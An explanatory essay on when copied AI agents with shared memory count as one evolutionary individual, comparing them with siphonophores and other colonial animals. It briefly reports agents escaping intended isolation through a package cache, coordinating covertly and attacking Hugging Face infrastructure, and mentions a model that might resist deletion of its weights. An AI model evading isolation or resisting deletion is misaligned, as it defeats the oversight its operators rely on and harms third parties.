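# When does a group of copied AI agents with shared memory become one evolutionary individual?

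## Copied agents, shared memory and what biologists mean by a new individual

An evolutionary individual is something that natural selection can act on as a whole. It reproduces, its offspring resemble it, and some individuals leave more offspring than others. A bacterium is an evolutionary individual, and so is a horse, although a horse consists of trillions of cells whose distant ancestors lived and reproduced alone. Evolutionary biologists have learned a good deal about how cells came to form animals and how to tell when a group has become an individual. The same question now arises for software. If a company runs a thousand AI agents from one trained model and has them all write to one store of notes, are the agents a thousand individuals or parts of one?

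Even for trees, counting bodies does not settle how many individuals there are. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, discusses an aspen grove in Utah with around 47,000 genetically identical trunks on a single root system. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) takes up a related philosophical question about AI: if language models have something like mental states, which entity do the states belong to? The evolutionary question depends on what reproduces, how the offspring differ, and which of them reproduce most, so answering it requires no view about minds.

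### Weights, agents and forks

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Each separate run of the model is an instance. An agent is an instance that acts over many steps, with tools, instructions and some memory. Its short-term memory is the context window, the text that the model takes in at each step, including the instructions, what the agent has done so far and the results of those actions. Two agents with the same weights can act differently if their context windows contain different text.

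Forking an agent starts a new one from its saved state, and the two then continue separately. In *Quine* (2026), a system that runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process, the child inherits its parent's context history, receives its own task and then fills a separate context window. *L3M* (2026), another system for running agents, allows a fork from any point in the source agent's log, so an agent can have offspring from the state it was in last week, which no animal can do. The fork inherits the source's persona and the transcript up to that point, and its permissions are no wider than the source's.

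Fresh agents running on the same weights share only their training, while forks also share a past up to the moment they split. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), most helper agents in the coding tool Claude Code start without the parent's conversation or memory, but a fork starts as a copy of the conversation. A fork that checks its parent's work therefore starts with the same conversation that produced the work.

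### Three ways to share a memory

Shared memory is a store outside the weights that several agents read and write. In most early groups, each agent kept its own memory and exchanged messages with the others. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), this led to duplicated work and fragmented context, so designers turned to central stores. It helps to distinguish three arrangements when considering individuality.

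| Arrangement | What the agents have in common | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| Private copy: each fork takes its own copy of the store at birth | Everything written before the fork | Everything written after it |
| Common board: all agents append to one board and leave each other's entries alone | The full record of posts | Private notes, and which posts each agent has read |
| Live store: all agents read and rewrite one store | The current contents, with every change | Each agent's context window and its record of its own steps |

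Working systems often mix private and shared memory. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for privacy in systems with several users, uses the term "hybrid memory" when every agent has a private store that only it can read, as well as access to a store that all can read and write. Another mixture appears in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which Carlini describes setting 16 instances of Anthropic's model Claude to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine code. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the core of the Linux operating system. According to course slides from UT Austin, each agent cloned the common repository, worked on its clone, merged in the other agents' changes and sent its own back. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small file into the common repository, and if its claim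 clashed with an earlier one, it had to try again. The private copies diverged during a task and then merged, whereas cell lineages in a growing animal mostly stay separate once they split.

Google's *Swarm*, a feature of its Antigravity coding product, is closer to the common board. Its named agents divide up a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a message board, and a verifier checks the results. Agents can also create a board that nobody planned. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents in test environments that OpenAI had meant to keep apart came across traces of one another in a cache of software packages and turned part of it into a message board. The evaluator METR investigated and counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board within a week. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack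 on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Abrahamsson and colleagues then tested a live store under controlled conditions. They gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a store that the prompt presented as the agent's own workspace. No prompt mentioned other agents. Two of the tasks were linked. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and another those of 659838 (39), and both had to report the product of the two sums, 1326, although neither had the other's number. Both agents got the answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in a second, independently built version. When each agent had a private store that looked the same, they never did.

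The same experiment also shows that a live store can connect its users only loosely. When the experimenters deleted an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, the number of runs in which one model's agents read each other's entries fell from all 50 to one, because the agents looked only once, at the start, when the store was still empty. In the run with the digits of 861298 and 659838, the other two agents had self-contained problems and saved their answers under the same name, so the second answer, 77, replaced the first, 52. The agent that had written 52 still had its own record of its steps, which changes to the store could not affect. It read back 77, judged it incorrect and submitted 52 anyway.

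Larger stores have this trouble on a larger scale, so sharing one is still far from sharing a nervous system. In *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) consider the most pressing open problem in the area to be consistency, which roughly means that agents do not act on conflicting versions of the same memory. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies failures that include outdated entries that spread, contradictions that persist and records whose origins are lost.

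### What makes a population Darwinian

How tightly a memory store connects its users is only part of the question. The evolutionary part begins with conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) gives them as variation, heredity and differential reproduction. The members of a set must differ from one another, their offspring must inherit the differences, and the differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves. Any set that meets these conditions is a Darwinian population, whether its members are organisms or computer files.

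Natural selection stops if any one of its conditions is missing. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes the case that matters most for agents, a model that copies its own weight file. Such a model reproduces easily and exactly, but it cannot evolve because nothing varies. Hintze also built very small language models that reproduce by writing out the program that trains their offspring. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring programs were exact copies. The errors in the rest were all fatal, since nearly any change broke the program. Hintze then padded the program with comments, which are text that the computer copies but never runs. In one offspring, the word "ever" became "evs." in a comment, and all 20 of its own offspring carried the error. This is heritable variation but not yet selection, because a misspelt comment doesn't affect how many offspring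 a model leaves.

Forked agents have identical weights, so only their memory and instructions can evolve. Suppose an operator runs 100 forks, each with its own copy of a memory store, and 20 of them have recorded a trick that doubles the number of jobs they finish. Every night the operator replaces the 100 agents with new forks of them, in proportion to the jobs each one finished. The share of agents with the trick rises from 20 per cent to a third after one night, half after two and two thirds after three. The agents are therefore a Darwinian population with the operator as their environment.

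If the same 100 agents instead share one live store, all of them can read the trick by morning. If they all use it, they no longer differ in this respect, so the operator can't select for it. The trick has spread without any agent leaving more offspring than another. If the operator ran several such groups, each with its own store, the groups could still differ, and selection could work on them, provided that the groups reproduce.

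That proviso is demanding. Rainey describes present AI systems as cases of "persistence without descent" because developers retrain and update them, and the improvements accumulate in a system that persists without producing offspring. A group of agents whose shared memory improves every month may also be persisting without reproducing.

### When a group becomes the thing that reproduces

An evolutionary transition in individuality is the process by which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Animals are the standard example. A liver cell still divides, but its descendants die with the body, and only egg and sperm cells produce the next generation. Similarly, in an insect colony, a honeybee worker spends its life rearing the queen's offspring, so it passes on its genes mainly through the queen. In Rainey's terms, the parts in both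 cases have come to share a reproductive fate.

La, Grochau‐Wright and colleagues (2025) write in *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* that a theory of such transitions has to explain how heritable variation in fitness arises at the level of the group when at first only the members had it. In their account, members begin to cooperate, which creates opportunities for cheating. Other mechanisms then limit the cheating, and members specialise, which leaves them unable to survive and reproduce on their own.

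La and colleagues also separate these events from the broader list of "major transitions" that John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry drew up in 1995. That list includes new ways of passing on information, such as the genetic code and human language. Language changed what people could learn from one another without turning groups of people into single organisms. A memory store shared by agents seems closer to language than to the first animal, because it is primarily a new way of passing on information.

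### Transitions among kin and among strangers

Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, follows the biologist David Queller in sorting transitions by whether the partners are related. Fraternal transitions unite relatives, as when cells formed animals and insects formed colonies. Egalitarian transitions unite unrelated partners, as when one single-celled organism engulfed another of a quite different kind. The complex cell, from which animals and plants descend, began this way.

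Fraternal and egalitarian transitions also face different difficulties. *Individuality Through Ecology* notes that research on fraternal transitions has concentrated on free riders, which are parts that use what the collective produces but contribute less than their share. Partners in an egalitarian transition have to coordinate their separate reproduction. Rainey adds that they must also acquire a joint heredity.

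Forks of one agent resemble the fraternal case, and an extreme form of it, since they begin as clones. Bourke explains why clones are special with Hamilton's rule, the standard condition for the evolution of altruism. In the version that applies to helping one's siblings, selection favours help when

*b* × *r*(sibling) > *c* × *r*(offspring),

where *b* is the number of extra siblings that the help produces, *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and *r* is relatedness. Among clones both values of *r* equal 1. A cell that forgoes two offspring and thereby adds three sister cells has gained, in evolutionary terms, and no other cell in the group has a different interest in the matter. For full siblings in a sexual family both values are 0.5, so the sum comes out the same way, but Bourke argues that families still have conflicts that clones lack, for instance over who replaces the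 founding queen.

I would be a mistake to carry this over to agents whole.

The interests of cloned cells coincide only while mutations are rare, and Bourke notes that cancer became a danger as bodies grew and cells divided more often. Agents carry their heritable differences in memory, and private copies of that memory begin to diverge at the first step after copying. A long history of selection also shaped the cooperation between an animal's cells. Copied agents have whatever dispositions training gave the model, and identical weights alone do not make one agent help another.

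A group might instead pair a planning agent built on one developer's model with a coding agent built on another's. Copying the planner does not copy the coder, and an operator can replace either one. Such a group is more like the host cell and its engulfed partner than a clone of cells, and it would have to link the two lines of descent before it could reproduce as a whole.

### Formation, maintenance, transformation

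Bourke divides a transition into three stages, which can overlap. In social group formation, separate individuals come together, or offspring stay with their parent, as the first animal cells did when they stuck together after dividing. Social group maintenance covers whatever keeps the group stable after that. Worker bees, for example, can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, and in many species of bees, ants and wasps the workers prevent one another from reproducing. In social group transformation, simple groups become complex ones through positive feedback, with a growing division of labour, above all between the members that reproduce and the members that do not. Bourke considers the transition complete only in this last stage, when the group has become an individual: a stable, discrete entity whose interdependent parts work towards common reproductive goals with little conflict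 among them. (Rival definitions exist, and the choice between them affects the verdict.)

Jacobus Boomsma, whose work Bourke reviews, rejects the gradual picture. He argues that a transition begins when helpers become irreversibly committed to helping, and that this happens only in groups closed to outside genes, never in open societies that slowly grow more complex. Bourke thinks these criteria are valuable but doubts that they fully explain how closure and commitment evolve. The disagreement matters less for agents than one might expect, because neither biologist would count a group as an individual merely because its members work well together.

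Cooperation alone is enough to form and maintain a group. Carlini's 16 agents formed a group when they began working on one repository, and they maintained it with claim files and merges. But they could have kept writing compilers this way without the team ever producing another team.

Siphonophores, drifting colonies of cloned animals that feed and swim as one body, are the best living guide to what transformation looks like. For a group of agents, the tests run in this order:

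1. **Candidate and standard.** What exactly might be the individual (the agents alone, or the agents with their store), and which definition must it meet?
2. **Reproduction.** Does the collective give rise to new collectives, and do they inherit its traits?
3. **Selection.** How much of the selection acts between collectives, and how much between the agents inside them?
4. **Competition.** Does anything stop agents from gaining at the collective's expense?
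5. **Division of labour.** Do some agents found the next generation while others work and leave no descendants in it?
6. **Dependence.** Could an agent still work, and leave forks of its own, outside the collective?

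## What siphonophores and other colonial animals show

Siphonophores are sea animals related to corals and jellyfish. Each one consists of many small attached bodies called zooids. The best-known species is the Portuguese man o' war, but many others are long and thin. Benningfield's *Siphonophores* mentions some that can exceed 130 feet while staying no thicker than a broomstick. The zooids of one colony are genetically identical, do different jobs, and share food through a common gut. A company that runs copies of one agent, gives them different roles and connects them to a shared memory has built something with broadly the same structure. How similar the two are depends on how a siphonophore grows and on what its zooids are.

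### How one egg becomes a colony

Siebert, Goetz and colleagues (2015), in *Stem cells in Nanomia bijuga (Siphonophora)*, set out the life cycle of a species that reaches about 15 centimetres in their drawing:

1. A sperm fertilises an egg, which develops within a day and a half into a planula, a simple larva with no zooids.
2. By the second day the larva has the bud of a tentacle. Half a day later it has a mouth at one end, and a gas-filled float is forming at the other.
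3. At one week it is a single polyp, a tube-shaped body with a mouth, and it has a float and two tentacles.
4. At 20 days it has grown a protective scale, and new zooids are budding along one side of its body.
5. The first working swimming bell appears, and the body of the founding polyp lengthens.
6. In the mature colony the founder's body has become the stem, and several feeding polyps hang from it along with all the other zooids.

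| Part of the mature colony | What it does | Where it forms |
|---|---|---|
| Float (not a zooid) | Keeps the colony buoyant | In the larva |
| Swimming bell | Drives the colony through the water | Front growth zone, near the float |
| Feeding polyp | Eats and digests prey; its one tentacle carries stinging cells | Second growth zone |
| Palpon | Helps with digestion, circulation and defence; has no mouth | Second growth zone, with later additions in older parts |
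| Bract | Shields its neighbours | Mostly the second growth zone |
| Male or female reproductive body | Makes sperm or eggs | At the bases of the palpons |

In the second growth zone, each group of zooids begins as a single bud, which splits into several smaller buds that grow into the group's different zooids. The lengthening stem carries the group backwards while the next bud forms, so the colony becomes a row of similar groups, with the youngest nearest the growth zone. The man o' war does not follow this plan, according to *Morphology and development of the Portuguese man of war, Physalia physalis*. Swimming bells also bud in sequence. Costello (2015), in *Multi-jet propulsion organized by clonal development in a colonial siphonophore*, filmed a single bell at the front turning the whole swimming section of a *Nanomia*. Benningfield adds that in at least one species the older, stronger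 bells at the back provide the thrust, so a bell's work depends partly on its age and position.

To find out which cells produce growth, Siebert and colleagues stained colonies for the activity of five genes that mark stem cells in related animals. They also kept six colonies for five hours in a chemical that labels dividing cells. Both signals were strong at the tips of the growth zones and in young buds, then faded as the zooids matured, except in a few places such as the bases of the tentacles and the developing reproductive bodies. The staining shows regions rather than single cells, so the map of stem cells is partly an inference. A mature swimming bell apparently keeps few, if any, cells that would let it become something else, which fits older observations that siphonophores regenerate poorly compared with other colonial animals.

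The colonies in these experiments came from the Pacific coast of North America. In *Siphonophore genome structure and the evolution of functional specialization*, Ahuja, Schultz and colleagues (2026) class such animals as a separate species, *Nanomia septata*. They sequenced its genome and found no feature clearly associated with the complexity of the colony. The gene families that guide development in this part of the animal kingdom had not expanded. The zooids differ in which genes they use, and 3,782 genes had a pattern of activity specific to one type of zooid.

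### Animals or organs?

Nineteenth-century zoologists disagreed about whether a zooid was an animal or an organ. The English zoologist T. H. Huxley coined the word in 1851 to avoid this question. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, he used it for a body that lives independently but is only one of several forms to develop from the same egg.

A year later Huxley (1852), in *Upon Animal Individuality*, argued the case from salps, transparent floating animals that are not close relatives of siphonophores. A solitary salp never produces eggs. It buds off a chain of salps of a second form, each carrying one egg that grows into a solitary salp. Both forms swim, feed and have nerves, so anyone who didn't know their life cycle would take them for separate animals. But the second form corresponds to the egg-bearing outgrowth on a *Hydra*, a small freshwater polyp, and the first form to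 the rest of the *Hydra*. Siphonophores and their relatives have intermediate forms, ranging from simple outgrowths to free-swimming jellyfish. So either the outgrowth on a *Hydra* is an animal, which Huxley thought absurd, or a swimming salp is an organ, which he thought startling.

Huxley defined an individual animal as everything that grows from a single egg, however many bodies that comes to. He rejected the ability to live alone as a test, using the example of the male argonaut, a relative of the octopus, which can detach an arm that then leads a separate existence, though nobody calls the arm an animal. Under his definition, a siphonophore is one animal, and so is a family of aphids that descends without sex from one egg, which Huxley estimated at nine or eleven zooids.

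Ernst Haeckel, the German zoologist who described the siphonophores that HMS Challenger collected in the 1870s, sorted his predecessors into two camps in *System der Siphonophoren auf phylogenetischer Grundlage entworfen* (1888). Huxley and others held the poly-organ theory, that a siphonophore is a single medusa (the free-swimming jellyfish form) whose organs have multiplied and changed. Their opponents held the poly-person theory, that it is a floating colony of polyp-like animals that division of labour has altered in very different ways.

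The dispute lasted because both camps accepted the anatomy but disagreed about the ancestry, which more dissection could not settle. A swimming bell, for example, has the structure of a jellyfish's umbrella without the stomach tube that normally hangs inside. Haeckel explained in his *Report on the Siphonophoræ* (1888) that one camp took the bell for the swimming organ of a jellyfish, and the other for a whole jellyfish whose stomach had degenerated. The camps disagreed about bracts in the same way, and Haeckel described the choice as one between an extra umbrella and an individual that had lost every organ except its umbrella.

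Haeckel thought that both were partly right. In his theory the larva is one medusa, and everything that buds from it is either another medusa or a displaced organ of one, so a long row of swimming bells may be the same organ repeated many times. *A Historical Consideration of the Siphonophores* notes that he presented the dispute as one that only an evolutionist could resolve. Part of his evidence no longer holds, because he traced siphonophores to two kinds of larva, and the animals that develop from one of them are not siphonophores, according to *A review of the siphonophore species mentioned in Haeckel's (1888b) Challenger Monograph*.

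### Descent, structure and function

George Mackie, who studied the physiology of siphonophores for decades, argued in 1963 that they had acquired organs by converting whole individuals into them. If he was right, a swimming bell is descended from a whole animal but functions as an organ, so the two camps had been answering different questions.

The work of Casey Dunn, a zoologist at Yale, and his collaborators has mostly supported this. Dunn and Wagner, in *The evolution and development of colony-level organization in the Siphonophora (Cnidaria, Hydrozoa)*, describe each zooid as homologous to a free-living solitary animal, meaning that both derive from the same ancestral body. Ahuja and colleagues found that swimming bells group with the male and female reproductive bodies in their gene activity, as expected if all are modified medusae. Feeding polyps resemble palpons, which look like polyps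 that lost their mouths. *Global Diversity and Review of Siphonophorae (Cnidaria: Hydrozoa)* suggests that swimming bells may have begun as reproductive medusae that stayed attached. Gene activity alone can't prove any of this, because the float, which is not a zooid, also groups with the swimming bells.

The poly-person camp was nearer the truth about what zooids evolved from. Huxley was also asking about descent, and he was right that the whole colony grows from one egg, but the origin of a particular colony is a separate question from the evolutionary ancestry of its parts.

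Zooids are harder to classify by their structure. Munro, Zapata and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Gene Expression across Species and Specialized Zooids in Siphonophora*, point out that zooids are multicellular bodies with their own cell types and specialised regions, which makes them more than organs in the usual sense. But many zooids lack parts that any free-living animal needs. In the man o' war, the feeding polyp has a mouth but no tentacle, and the tentacle belongs to another zooid, a special palpon. The two zooids probably derive from one ancestral polyp that had a mouth and a tentacle. When Munro and colleagues compared them, 976 genes were more active in the palpon and 606 in the feeding polyp. They also compared feeding polyps of two colours and sizes in another siphonophore, *Bargmannia elongata*, and found only 36 genes more active in one type and eight in the other. It is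 therefore not always clear when two zooids count as different kinds.

In function, a siphonophore's zooids resemble organs more than separate animals. Munro and colleagues accept the comparison with organs for what zooids do, but not for how they evolved or how they develop. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *About Siphonophores* states more bluntly that none of the parts could function on its own.

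The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould concluded in *A Most Ingenious Paradox* that siphonophores are both organisms and colonies, and neither, because they lie on a continuum between the two. Oderberg, in *Siphonophores*, describes something like this as the current consensus and rejects it. He argues that every living thing is an organism, a part of one or a collection of them, and never more than one of these. The evolutionary question does not depend on who is right. If whole colonies vary, reproduce and pass on their differences, selection can act on them, whatever their zooids used to be. An agent's past as a separate worker therefore does not count against treating the collective it has joined as an evolutionary individual.

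### Colonies with less integration

Most colonial animals are much less integrated. According to *Coloniality, clonality, and modularity in animals* (2021), nearly half of the animal phyla, the main divisions of the animal kingdom, contain species that reproduce asexually, and these species often form colonies of identical modules. Macmillan's *Some animals form colonies of genetically identical, physiologically integrated individuals* describes the loosest colonies as ones whose members are connected but all function alike. In many corals, for example, each polyp has its own mouth and tentacles and is much like the others.

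Corals also differ in how closely their polyps are connected. When the water gets too warm, corals can bleach, that is, lose the algae living in their tissue. Swain, in *Physiological integration of coral colonies is correlated with bleaching resistance*, compared 88 species and found significantly less bleaching in those with closely connected polyps. Biologists had thought that close connections made bleaching more likely. This correlation across species doesn't show that the connections themselves protect the coral, and it doesn't suggest that closely connected corals are evolving toward siphonophore-like colonies.

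Bryozoans, small filter-feeders that often grow as crusts or tufts on rocks and seaweed, divide labor more than corals do. Apart from a few solitary species, they are the only exclusively colonial phylum, and every zooid in a colony is a clone of its founder, according to *Key novelties in the evolution of the aquatic colonial phylum Bryozoa*. Most zooids feed, but a few kinds do other work. Treibergs and Giribet (2020), in *Differential Gene Expression Between Polymorphic Zooids of the Marine Bryozoan Bugulina stolonifera*, studied a species with two such kinds. One is shaped like a bird's beak and does not feed, and the other forms a branching network that anchors the colony. *Architecture of Anoteropora latirostris (Bryozoa, Cheilostomata) and implications for their biomineralization* notes that other bryozoans have zooids for cleaning.

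*Hydractinia*, a much closer relative of the siphonophores, is the most useful comparison for thinking about shared memory. *Differential gene expression between functionally specialized polyps of the colonial hydrozoan Hydractinia* describes four types of polyp, for feeding, reproduction and two sorts of defence, all connected by a common gut. *Hydractinia* therefore has most of a siphonophore's main features. But, as Siebert and colleagues explain, it keeps stem cells throughout the tubes between its polyps, so it can add polyps in many places, and no two colonies have quite the same layout. They suggest that siphonophores became so precisely organised by confining their stem cells to the growth zones. If so, the common gut does not explain their more precise organisation.

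Venit reports in *Interzooidal connection predicts division of labor in colonial marine invertebrates* that the type of connection between zooids predicts whether a colony has division of labour. This too suggests asking how a group's members are connected, not only whether they are.

There is no evidence that colonies tend to become as integrated as siphonophores given enough time. Bryozoan skeletons have been abundant in the fossil record since the Ordovician period, more than 440 million years ago, and about 6,300 described species are alive today, compared with a little over 175 known siphonophores. Dunn and Wagner consider siphonophore zooids more specialised than those of any other colonial animal. The floating colonies that Haeckel mistook for siphonophores come closer than most. One of them, *Porpita porpita*, is a disc up to about 39 millimetres across, with feeding and reproductive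 zooids underneath and others around the rim that catch prey, according to *Zooid arrangement and colony growth in Porpita porpita*. Such cases are few, and loosely integrated colonies can evidently do well for a very long time without becoming more integrated. A team of agents may also do well for a long time without becoming one individual.

### A common store is not quite a common gut

A shared memory store resembles a colony's shared gut because both let members specialise by supplying something they need. A siphonophore's swimming bells can't feed themselves and live on what the feeding polyps catch. Similarly, an agent that has never opened a log file can act on another agent's summary of it. But a shared store is weak evidence that a group of agents has become one individual, since *Hydractinia* colonies also share a gut and are still loose and irregular.

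Food also differs from notes in that it is used up when shared. If ten zooids share 100 units of food and one takes 19 units instead of ten, the other nine get only nine each. If one of ten agents writes down how to fix a bug, each of the ten can read the whole note. Zooids that share food therefore have conflicting interests unless something aligns them, while an agent loses almost nothing by sharing a note. Notes can still be lost when one agent overwrites another's, as happened in the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues. Errors also spread differently, because a false note reaches every reader in full, whereas a bad meal is diluted as it moves through the gut.

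A group of agents uses up computing time. Carlini's compiler-writing agents cost roughly $10 a session, and money spent on one session was not available for another. The budget is therefore a better counterpart to a siphonophore's food than shared memory is. However, the budget doesn't pass through the memory store, and in most present systems the operator decides how to divide it, whereas a siphonophore catches its own food.

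### Buds, forks and eggs

Forking resembles budding because both produce genetically or computationally identical copies without sex. But a fork inherits everything its parent has read and done, while a bud grows from unspecialised tissue in a growth zone and inherits nothing from what the mature zooids further down the stem have done. The helper agents in Claude Code that begin without the parent's conversation are closer to buds, because they come from a common template and specialise afterwards according to their roles.

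An operator can turn a testing agent into a planning agent with one sentence of instruction and change it back an hour later, whereas no signal will turn a swimming bell into a feeding polyp. In *Nanomia*, the different zooids are the product of a long evolutionary history in which colonies reproduced as wholes. In a group of agents, the same variety of roles may reflect only the operator's recent instructions, so it is not by itself evidence of such a history. Roles would be harder to reverse if an operator trained a separate set of weights for each, but the agents would then no longer be copies of one model. Nor would identical weights show that a group of agents is integrated, any more than the genome of *Nanomia* shows how complex its colonies are.

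Siphonophore colonies and groups of agents differ most in how they begin. A *Nanomia* colony makes both eggs and sperm, and each new colony grows its float, stem and zooids from one fertilised egg. Fertilisation mixes the genes of two parents, and repeated budding then copies the result into every zooid. Inherited differences are therefore mainly between colonies, where selection on whole colonies can act on them, and hardly at all between the zooids of one colony. In a group of agents, the differences are usually inside the group from the start, because an operator starts several agents at once, often with different instructions, and connects them to a memory store that may already hold an earlier group's notes. If the store is kept while the agents are replaced, the new group looks more like an old colony with replacement zooids than like an offspring.

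If a saved state takes the place of the egg, Huxley's rule would count every agent ever forked from that state as part of one individual, even forks that two rival companies ran against each other. The rule would also exclude the memory store. A siphonophore's gut grows from the same egg as its zooids, but the store is separate software that doesn't come from the agents' saved state. An operator can set it up before the first agent starts and keep it after the last one stops.

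## Choosing the candidate and the standard it must meet

Huxley's rule causes problems for aphids as well as agents, because it counts a whole clone of insects as one animal. Clarke (2013), in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*, describes the mistake a biologist would make by counting this way. Suppose every aphid in a clone carries the gene variant A1 in spring. One insect then acquires a mutation, A2, which lets it leave more offspring, and by the end of summer 80 per cent of the clone carries A2. The biologist, who sees one animal with no selection inside it, expects next year's clones to carry mostly A1, although most of the insects that could found them now carry A2. A biologist who counted the insects separately would have predicted the change.

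The wrong unit therefore leads to wrong predictions, and software offers more units to choose from than aphids do.

### One trunk or the whole grove

Kulveit argues in *The Pando Problem* that people rarely notice this choice because in humans the possible boundaries coincide. When people read that Reinhold Messner climbed Everest, they don't wonder whether his body, his mind or his motivation reached the summit. In Pando, the aspen grove in Utah, the boundaries differ. Felling one trunk leaves the others standing, so in one sense each trunk is an individual, but all of them share one set of genes and one root system. It is also unclear whether a clone of the grove planted somewhere else, or a branch from an unrelated aspen grafted onto one of the trunks, would belong to the grove.

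An AI system has at least as many boundaries. Kulveit lists a single conversation, everything that runs on the same weights, and a family of models that keeps its name and character through successive updates. The unit could also be a character, such as the helpful assistant called Claude. One set of weights can produce many characters, and another set could probably produce an existing character after enough further training. All of today's leading models might also form one loose collective, because their training has been so similar. The essay aims to improve intuition and reports no experiments, and its argument for this last boundary relies on comparisons with fungal networks and European colonists.

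The choice still has practical consequences. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. It is hard to get a real fight because one brain controls both hands. Anyone who sets one AI to check another, or who wants to measure competition between agents, has to know where one competitor stops and the next begins.

Asking the agents what they identify with would not settle which candidate to choose, because an answer that changes with the prompt is little evidence of descent. Douglas and colleagues (2026) found in *The Artificial Self* that telling a model to adopt a different boundary for itself can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. A model that identifies with its weights might try to prevent their deletion, while one that identifies with its character might try to get its transcripts into the next model's training data. A shared character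 also does not make two groups into one. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) similarly argues that two systems can have the same "functional self" and still be separate candidates for moral concern.

### Four boundaries around ten agents

Suppose a firm rents a model from its developer and uses it to repair clients' software. For its first client, it starts ten agents that share a live store. Every Friday it stops the two agents that fixed the fewest bugs and forks two replacements from the best ones. When the firm wins a new client, it makes a new team by forking all ten agents in its most profitable team and copying their store. When a client leaves, the firm stops that client's team and deletes the store.

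If the unit is a single conversation, meaning one agent's run from start to finish, then the runs form a Darwinian population and the team is only the place where they compete. The runs differ, they inherit their parents' context, and those that fix bugs well are forked more often.

If the unit is all copies of the weights, it includes the copies run by thousands of other customers. Nothing would then evolve, because starting another agent only makes the unit larger. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) describes how the ecologist Daniel Janzen applied this reasoning to dandelions, which can make seeds without sex. Janzen regarded a whole scattered clone as one very large tree without a trunk.

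If the unit is a team, meaning the ten agents and their shared store, then evolution occurs among teams. Teams differ in what their stores contain, new teams inherit those contents, and profitable teams found more teams. A team might therefore be an individual, or be becoming one, although selection among its agents also continues every Friday.

Adding the firm to the candidate changes the verdict again, because the firm competes with other firms and can go bankrupt but has no offspring. The Friday replacements are selection by the environment if the firm is outside the boundary, but they look more like a body clearing out its worn-out cells if the firm is included.

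A good candidate among such boundaries is one drawn around the things that are copied together, win or lose together in competition, and end together.

| Possible unit | What a new one copies | What it competes for | What ends with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's run | The parent's context | One of the team's ten places | Its context window, but not the store |
| All copies of the weights | There is no new one; each copy enlarges the old one | Customers, against other models | Every agent that runs on them |
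| Ten agents and their store | Ten saved states and the store | Clients, against the firm's other teams | The agents and the store |
| The agents, the store and the firm | There is no new one | Clients, against other firms | All teams and contracts |

Two units pass, the single run and the team with its store. We should expect this early in a transition, when the parts and the whole both reproduce, and further tests are needed to find out whether selection acts more strongly on runs or on teams. The lists also show that the store belongs to the team, because the firm copies and deletes it along with the agents. If the firm kept one permanent store for all its clients, the store would be part of the teams' environment.

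Sometimes the lists disagree, as they can in nature. A lichen consists of a fungus and algae living together. Godfrey-Smith explains that it can reproduce by shedding pieces that contain both partners, but that the fungus may also release spores, which form a new lichen only if they meet the right algae. When an operator forks a team's agents and connects them to another team's store, the agents reproduce much as the fungus does through spores. In that case the agents, the store and the combination each need testing.

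### Bottleneck, reproductive specialisation and integration

Once there is a candidate, it needs a standard to meet. Clarke finds at least fifteen definitions of a biological individual in the literature. One of the most useful comes from Godfrey-Smith, who rates collectives on three features. Sterner (2015), in *Pathways to pluralism about biological individuality*, sets them out:

- **Bottleneck (B).** Every new collective must pass through a narrow stage, such as a single fertilised egg.
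- **Reproductive specialisation (G, for germ line).** Some parts found the next generation, and the rest work without leaving descendants in it.
- **Integration (I).** The parts function together as a whole.

All three are matters of degree, so a collective occupies a point in a three-dimensional chart. In a set of reviews by Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), Dennett places humans in the corner where all three scores are high. He says they share important features with oaks and with *Volvox*, a green alga that forms a hollow ball of cells, that they do not share with aspens or herds of buffalo.

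Each feature makes it harder for the parts to evolve independently. After a bottleneck, all the cells of a body descend from one cell, so they vary little and selection among them has little effect. With a separate germ line, a skin cell's position in the body prevents it from leaving descendants in the next generation, whatever its own qualities. Godfrey-Smith calls this loss of evolutionary independence "de-Darwinizing".

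A group can have some of these features without the others. Godfrey-Smith (2014), in *Philosophy of Biology*, mentions sea anemones that form mats in which some members reproduce and others, the "warriors", fight neighbouring colonies. The mat therefore has some reproductive specialisation, but it has very little integration because its members interact only with those nearby. Sterner mainly objects that Godfrey-Smith does not explain why these three features should be enough. They are the ones that matter in animals, but software may have other ways of controlling its parts.

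### High cooperation and low conflict

David Queller and Joan Strassmann do not require such features. In *Problems of multi-species organisms*, they define an organism as a unit whose subunits have all evolved to be highly cooperative, with very little conflict. Their paper *Beyond society* (2009) lists traits that are not essential, including physical contact, close relatedness, development from a single cell, a separate germ line and membership of one species.

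Slides by Queller chart dozens of cases by their levels of cooperation and conflict. Groups with much cooperation and little conflict are organisms, those with much of both are societies, those with little of either are simple groups, and those with little cooperation and much conflict are competitors. The Portuguese man o' war is classed as an organism, though it is made of many animals. Queller and Strassmann do not count a human city as an organism, because its people cooperate a great deal but also have far too many conflicts.

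This standard admits the widest range of agent groups, since a planner and a coder from different developers could qualify as easily as ten forks. The words "have evolved" make it hard to apply. Ten agents may cooperate smoothly because their developer trained the model to be helpful, without any history of selection on teams. An observer could not tell from the agents' behaviour alone whether their cooperation came from training or from such selection.

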